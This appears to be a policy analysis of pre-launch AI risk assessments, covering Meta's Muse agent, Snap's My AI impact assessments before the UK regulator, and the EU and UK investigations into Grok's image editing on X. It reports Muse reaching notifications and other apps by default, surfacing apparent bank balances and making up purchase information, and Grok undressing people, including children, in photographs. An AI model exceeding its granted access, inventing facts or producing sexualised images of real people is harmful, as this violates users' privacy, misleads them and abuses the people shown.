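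Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want companies to publish their risk assessments, but complete assessments could reveal unreleased products or weaknesses that an abuser could exploit. Meta could avoid both problems by publishing only its audit results, including how many decisions it checked, how it chose them and how many serious risks it missed.

### Launches and errors in 2026

By early December 2026, no public report had clearly traced a harmful launch to the automated reviews. The most serious candidate is Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September and that had more than 10 million downloads in its first months. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees reported alarming behaviour. Muse sent two bank balances to a man who normally discussed fishing weather with it, and he feared they were somebody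 else's. It reminded a woman to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had not knowingly given it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse could access notifications on Android phones by default.

According to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026), Meta called the cases isolated incidents. It is unclear whether the bank balances belonged to anybody, because Muse had also given users made-up information about purchases. A reviewer could have questioned the default permission before launch, but the reported facts do not show whether anyone did, or whether Muse had an automated review. The agent was central to Meta's plans for AI revenue, so people may well have reviewed it closely.

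Other errors that year involved different systems. In June, Meta paused an internal programme that recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI, after sensitive data it had collected became accessible across the company. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) questions Meta's control of data but does not connect the exposure to Meta's launch reviews. Hutchinson's *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (2026) reports that in October, automated security software wrongly restricted the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement. That software polices live accounts and has no role in approving products.

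Written records of Muse's privacy review should exist, because the FTC order requires Meta to document the review of every new product, including the safeguards and the decision. The FTC can request the quarterly reports that contain these records. They could show whether Meta had identified the notification permission as a risk before millions of people installed the app.

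## The legal duty to assess risks first: Snapchat's My AI and Grok on X

The FTC order that makes Meta document its privacy reviews applies to Meta alone, because of the company's past conduct. British and European laws require whole classes of companies to assess risks before anything has gone wrong. Two chatbots on social apps show how these laws work in practice. In 2023, Snap released My AI, a chatbot inside its messaging app Snapchat, after a written assessment that the UK's data protection regulator later called cursory. In late 2025, Elon Musk's social network X let users edit photographs with the chatbot Grok, and the European Commission suspects that X skipped the required assessment.

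### What the three laws require

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), like the EU law it is based on, requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before using personal data in ways likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year and before deploying any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to update their assessment of illegal content before making any significant change, as the law firm Katten explains in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*.

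| | UK GDPR | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Any organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Services where people in the UK see other users' content, and search services |
| Risks covered | Harm to people's rights and freedoms | Illegal content and harm to rights, elections, public security, minors and wellbeing | Illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, content harmful to them |
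| What the company must write | A description of the data use, why it is necessary and proportionate, the risks and the safeguards | A report on the risks and safeguards, which it publishes after a yearly outside audit | A record of how it made the assessment and what it found |
| Maximum fine | £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
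| Power to stop a product | The regulator can order the company to stop using the data | The Commission can impose urgent interim measures, and repeated violations can lead to a block | The regulator can ask a court to cut off payments, advertising or access |

Under all three laws, the company is the first to decide whether a risk is "high", an impact "critical" or a change "significant". As with Meta's questionnaires, this means a new risk that looks routine may never be assessed.

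The laws also cover different products. The invented evening check-in would almost certainly need a DPIA, because people would tell the chatbot about their health and marriages. The Online Safety Act might not apply if only the user could see the conversation. The DSA's extra duties would depend on the company's size. The Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in 2026, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Companies have four months to comply after the Commission notifies them, so a plan like OpenAI's erotica feature might soon need an assessment before release in the EU.

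### Snap's first four assessments

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. My AI runs on OpenAI's technology. When a user writes to it, Snap sends OpenAI the message and some earlier ones, along with the user's city (if the user shares it), whether the user is under 18, and Snap's instructions for the chatbot. Snap checks the reply against a list of terms before showing it. If a message suggests the user wants to buy something, Microsoft can supply an advertisement to go with the answer.

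Snap discussed the risks of My AI in meetings on 22–24 February and dated its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) Friday 24 February. It released My AI to paying subscribers just three days later, on Monday, and to all UK users on 19 April. These dates come from *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains how it handled the case. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

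Releasing the chatbot to subscribers first was a form of staged rollout, but the subscribers were unusually young. People aged 13 to 17 made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users, according to a figure Snap supplied in 2024. They made up about 25.5% of daily subscribers in March 2023, and about 35.5% of My AI's daily users before the wider release. The first stage therefore exposed a disproportionate number of teenagers, and Snap stated in its own assessment that the risks were worse for them.

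The regulator met Snap the day after the wider release and later asked to see the assessment. Snap declined at first, calling it a "live document", and the ICO then used its legal powers to demand every version. There were four by the end of May. In October 2023, the ICO provisionally found faults in each part of the assessment that the law requires:

- **Description.** Snap had not properly explained how it used conversations for advertising, how long it kept different kinds of data, or what sensitive information users were likely to reveal.
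- **Necessity and proportionality.** Snap had not considered how a generative chatbot differed from Snapchat's search function, or whether people would tell it different things.
- **Risks.** Snap had not assessed the risks of showing advertisements to teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, or of teenagers failing to understand what happened to their data.
- **Safeguards.** Snap wrote that the risks were "compounded" for teenagers, but neither version written before the April release listed any safeguard specific to them. It also relied on an on-screen warning against sharing sensitive information, then removed the warning without explaining why.

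All four versions also rated the risk to teenagers as "high" even after safeguards. Under Article 36 of the UK GDPR, a company that finds this must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data. The consultation can take eight weeks, or longer for complex cases, so it could have delayed the February release until late April. Snap did not consult the ICO. It later said that it had meant to write "medium", and that nobody noticed the mistake as staff copied it from one version to the next. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed witness statement. The ICO noted some inconsistency in Snap's explanations but accepted that the rating was an error.

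If Snap's explanation is right, the word "high" was an error that Snap failed to correct in four rounds of a process it called "careful, thorough and rigorous." The word mattered because, if it was correct, the regulator should have seen the product before any teenager used it.

### The fifth assessment

Snap submitted a fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023, almost nine months after it first released My AI. It assessed seven general risks, then went through the 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing services for children. For each risk, Snap explained its ratings, listed its safeguards and said why it had rejected alternatives. One of the seven risks was that teenagers might rely too heavily on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. Snap wrote about emotional dependence because data protection law required the assessment, nearly two years before OpenAI announced standard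 tests for it.

The table shows how Snap rated four of the risks.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating before safeguards | Rating after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see unsuitable content or advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers don't understand how Snap uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Users share sensitive data that others could misuse | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |
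| Excessive profiling harms vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |

The first three rows have the same likelihood and severity, but Snap rated two of the risks "high" and the other "medium". The difference may be justified, because "probable" in the row on sensitive data seems to describe the chance that users share such data, not the chance that somebody misuses it. Still, a reader who sees only the final ratings could not tell how Snap reached them.

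Snap also changed the product. In December 2023, it introduced a revised notice for first-time users of My AI, which the DPIA counts as a safeguard against sharing sensitive data. Parents could already see whether a teenager was using My AI, and by February 2024 they could switch it off. Snap listed measures to make the chatbot less useful for homework, and instructions for OpenAI's model to give under-18s age-appropriate answers.

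### Why Snap paid no penalty

The ICO had proposed an order that would have made Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until it produced a proper assessment. Snap then produced one, so the order was no longer needed, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. The ICO assessed Snap's compliance as of 22 November 2023 and made no final finding on whether the launch assessment had broken the law.

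This was a defensible way to handle a new technology, because Snap corrected the faults within seven weeks of the provisional notice, much sooner than a court battle would have ended. But the law requires companies to assess the risks before they start using personal data, and the ICO let Snap finish its assessment while millions of people could already use the chatbot. When it closed the case, the ICO told companies in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) to consider data protection risks before bringing generative AI to market. It did not fine Snap, though, and a company deciding how long to spend on its own assessment could reasonably give that more weight than the warning.

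The ICO also judged whether the fifth assessment was complete, but mostly did not decide whether it was correct. For example, Snap concluded that people would probably be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. The ICO made no finding on whether that was reasonable, although it had evidence that users were sharing information about their ethnicity and sexual orientation. The published decision mentions a daily log of problems with My AI's answers from April to June 2023, after the release, but describes no test of the answers before the release.

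### Grok's image editing on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could type a request under somebody's photograph and have Grok alter it, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*. Many asked it to undress the person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the targets included children, and that some of the altered pictures showed them in sexual poses or suffering physical harm. It cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from a sample.

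X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers. Under pressure from European regulators, it then announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes, according to a Guardian report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026, described in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to mental and physical wellbeing. It is also examining whether X wrote a separate risk assessment of Grok's features and sent it to the Commission before deploying them.

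Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that Grok was "nowhere" in the risk reports X had published, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. X could have written a separate assessment without publishing it, but a senior official said there were grounds to believe it had made none when it introduced Grok's features, according to the German broadcaster DW. X responded by pointing to its 14 January statement on new restrictions, which included a block, in places "where it's illegal", on images of people in revealing clothing. As DW reported it, X did not address whether it had studied the risks before introducing the features.

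Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in any of X's three annual reports. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or one of its related systems. One of the reports rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing it. Even if those controls worked well for pictures that users upload, that would not show they worked for a tool that makes new ones.

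X had little excuse for missing this risk. "Nudification" apps were already notorious among child safety experts, and the Commission had sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. An afternoon of red teaming would very probably have shown that Grok would generate images undressing people. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. That would help explain why nobody did this testing or why nobody acted on the results, but the public evidence doesn't establish which.

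### The cases against X in December 2026

In early December 2026, more than ten months after opening its investigation, the Commission had not published even preliminary findings on Grok. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover. DW reports that the Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules. Vergnolle notes that European regulators are under intense pressure from the US government to enforce the law less strictly.

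Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, started faster. It contacted X on Monday 5 January and demanded an explanation by that Friday. On 12 January it opened an investigation, which it said would cover, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the case was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without an age check could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to Grok, and Ofcom set aside the questions about X's duties to protect children without deciding them.

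Ofcom's case does not include xAI, which developed Grok. In February, Ofcom said the Online Safety Act limits its power to investigate standalone chatbots that create illegal images, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). Ofcom could examine how pictures spread on X but had less power over the product that made them. The ICO opened a separate investigation into Grok.

Ofcom also lacks a quick way to stop a dangerous feature. It has to ask a court to restrict a service, and an interim order requires almost as much evidence as a final one. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the head of Ofcom's online safety work suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order a company to take temporary action in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). With that power, Ofcom might have been able to suspend Grok's image editing in the first days of January while it checked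 whether X had assessed the feature's risks.

### American questions and promises

No general US federal law requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks before release, but the FTC can demand information from them. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm their companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how the companies approve chatbot characters and make money from users' engagement.

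These questions cover much of what a good risk assessment would contain, and they address testing more directly than the UK GDPR does. The companies must answer, but the orders set no standard that a product has to meet and do not delay any launch, because the FTC issued them under a power meant for studying an industry. Such studies can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff's report in September 2024, enough time for a chatbot company to replace its models several times.

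The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer. Snap and Microsoft are not among them.

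Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until the standards exist, it is hard to say what the auditors will check. They could confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its procedures, but Meta's chatbot standards showed that a company can faithfully follow a bad rule. A more useful audit would let outsiders choose some launches, test the products and compare the results with what the company wrote before launch.

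X's experience in Europe shows the limits of relying on auditors. The DSA already requires X to pay for a yearly outside audit, yet X's reports still omitted Grok. A yearly audit also comes too late to stop a feature that does its harm within two weeks.

### Better studies or more documents

Legal pressure has improved some assessments. Snap's fifth DPIA was much more thorough than its first four, and parents gained a way to turn My AI off while the ICO's case was under way. In a separate case under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom said Snapchat had materially improved its assessment of illegal content after enforcement pressure, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. In both cases, the company was already under a legal duty when it wrote the weaker assessment, and it improved the assessment only after a regulator had read it and objected.

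A written duty also makes neglect easier to prove. Under the DSA, the Commission can investigate X's failure to mention Grok without having to prove that a better assessment would have prevented each harmful image. Without the law, that failure would have been an ordinary business decision.

But a company can describe a risk year after year and do little about it. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged across the company's first four annual reports, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the findings, but they fit Citron and Waldman's worry that paperwork for regulators is displacing efforts to make products healthier.

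The same case suggests that the Commission now looks at the quality of an assessment as well as its existence. It criticised Meta for not properly assessing how likely and severe the scams were, or the specific tactics scammers use, such as AI-generated videos of public figures. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission made a similar preliminary criticism in November of TikTok, whose feed can show people one video after another about sadness or body image. Such scrutiny is more likely to improve how companies study risks than checking for missing headings, but it is slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024.

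In the UK, outsiders can rarely check how good a company's risk assessment is. MLex criticises the Online Safety Act for depending on these assessments while revealing little about what happens to them. Companies don't have to publish their data protection impact assessments either, and the public knows about Snap's mainly because the Information Commissioner's Office investigated.

The UK GDPR may discourage companies from rating risks candidly. A company that rates the remaining risk "high" has to consult the regulator and may wait eight weeks or more to launch. It can avoid that delay by rating the risk "medium". The ICO accepted that Snap had not changed its rating for this reason, but any product team with a launch date would be tempted to. Regulators could reduce the temptation by reading a random sample of assessments rated "medium" or "low", because the missed risks, as with Meta's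 automated reviews, will be among the cases that nobody has looked at.

They could also ask for the evidence behind each rating. None of the three laws specifies how many conversations a company must test before it calls a harm "remote". By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. If companies had to record the number of trials, the version they tested and what they did about the failures, a regulator could quickly see whether a rating was based on testing or only on internal discussion.

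The duties are likely to work best against known harms, such as Grok's undressing of people in photographs, because a regulator can easily ask why an assessment leaves them out. They are much weaker against harms that develop slowly, such as dependence. Snap could name that risk in its assessment but could not have measured it in the few days before it released My AI.
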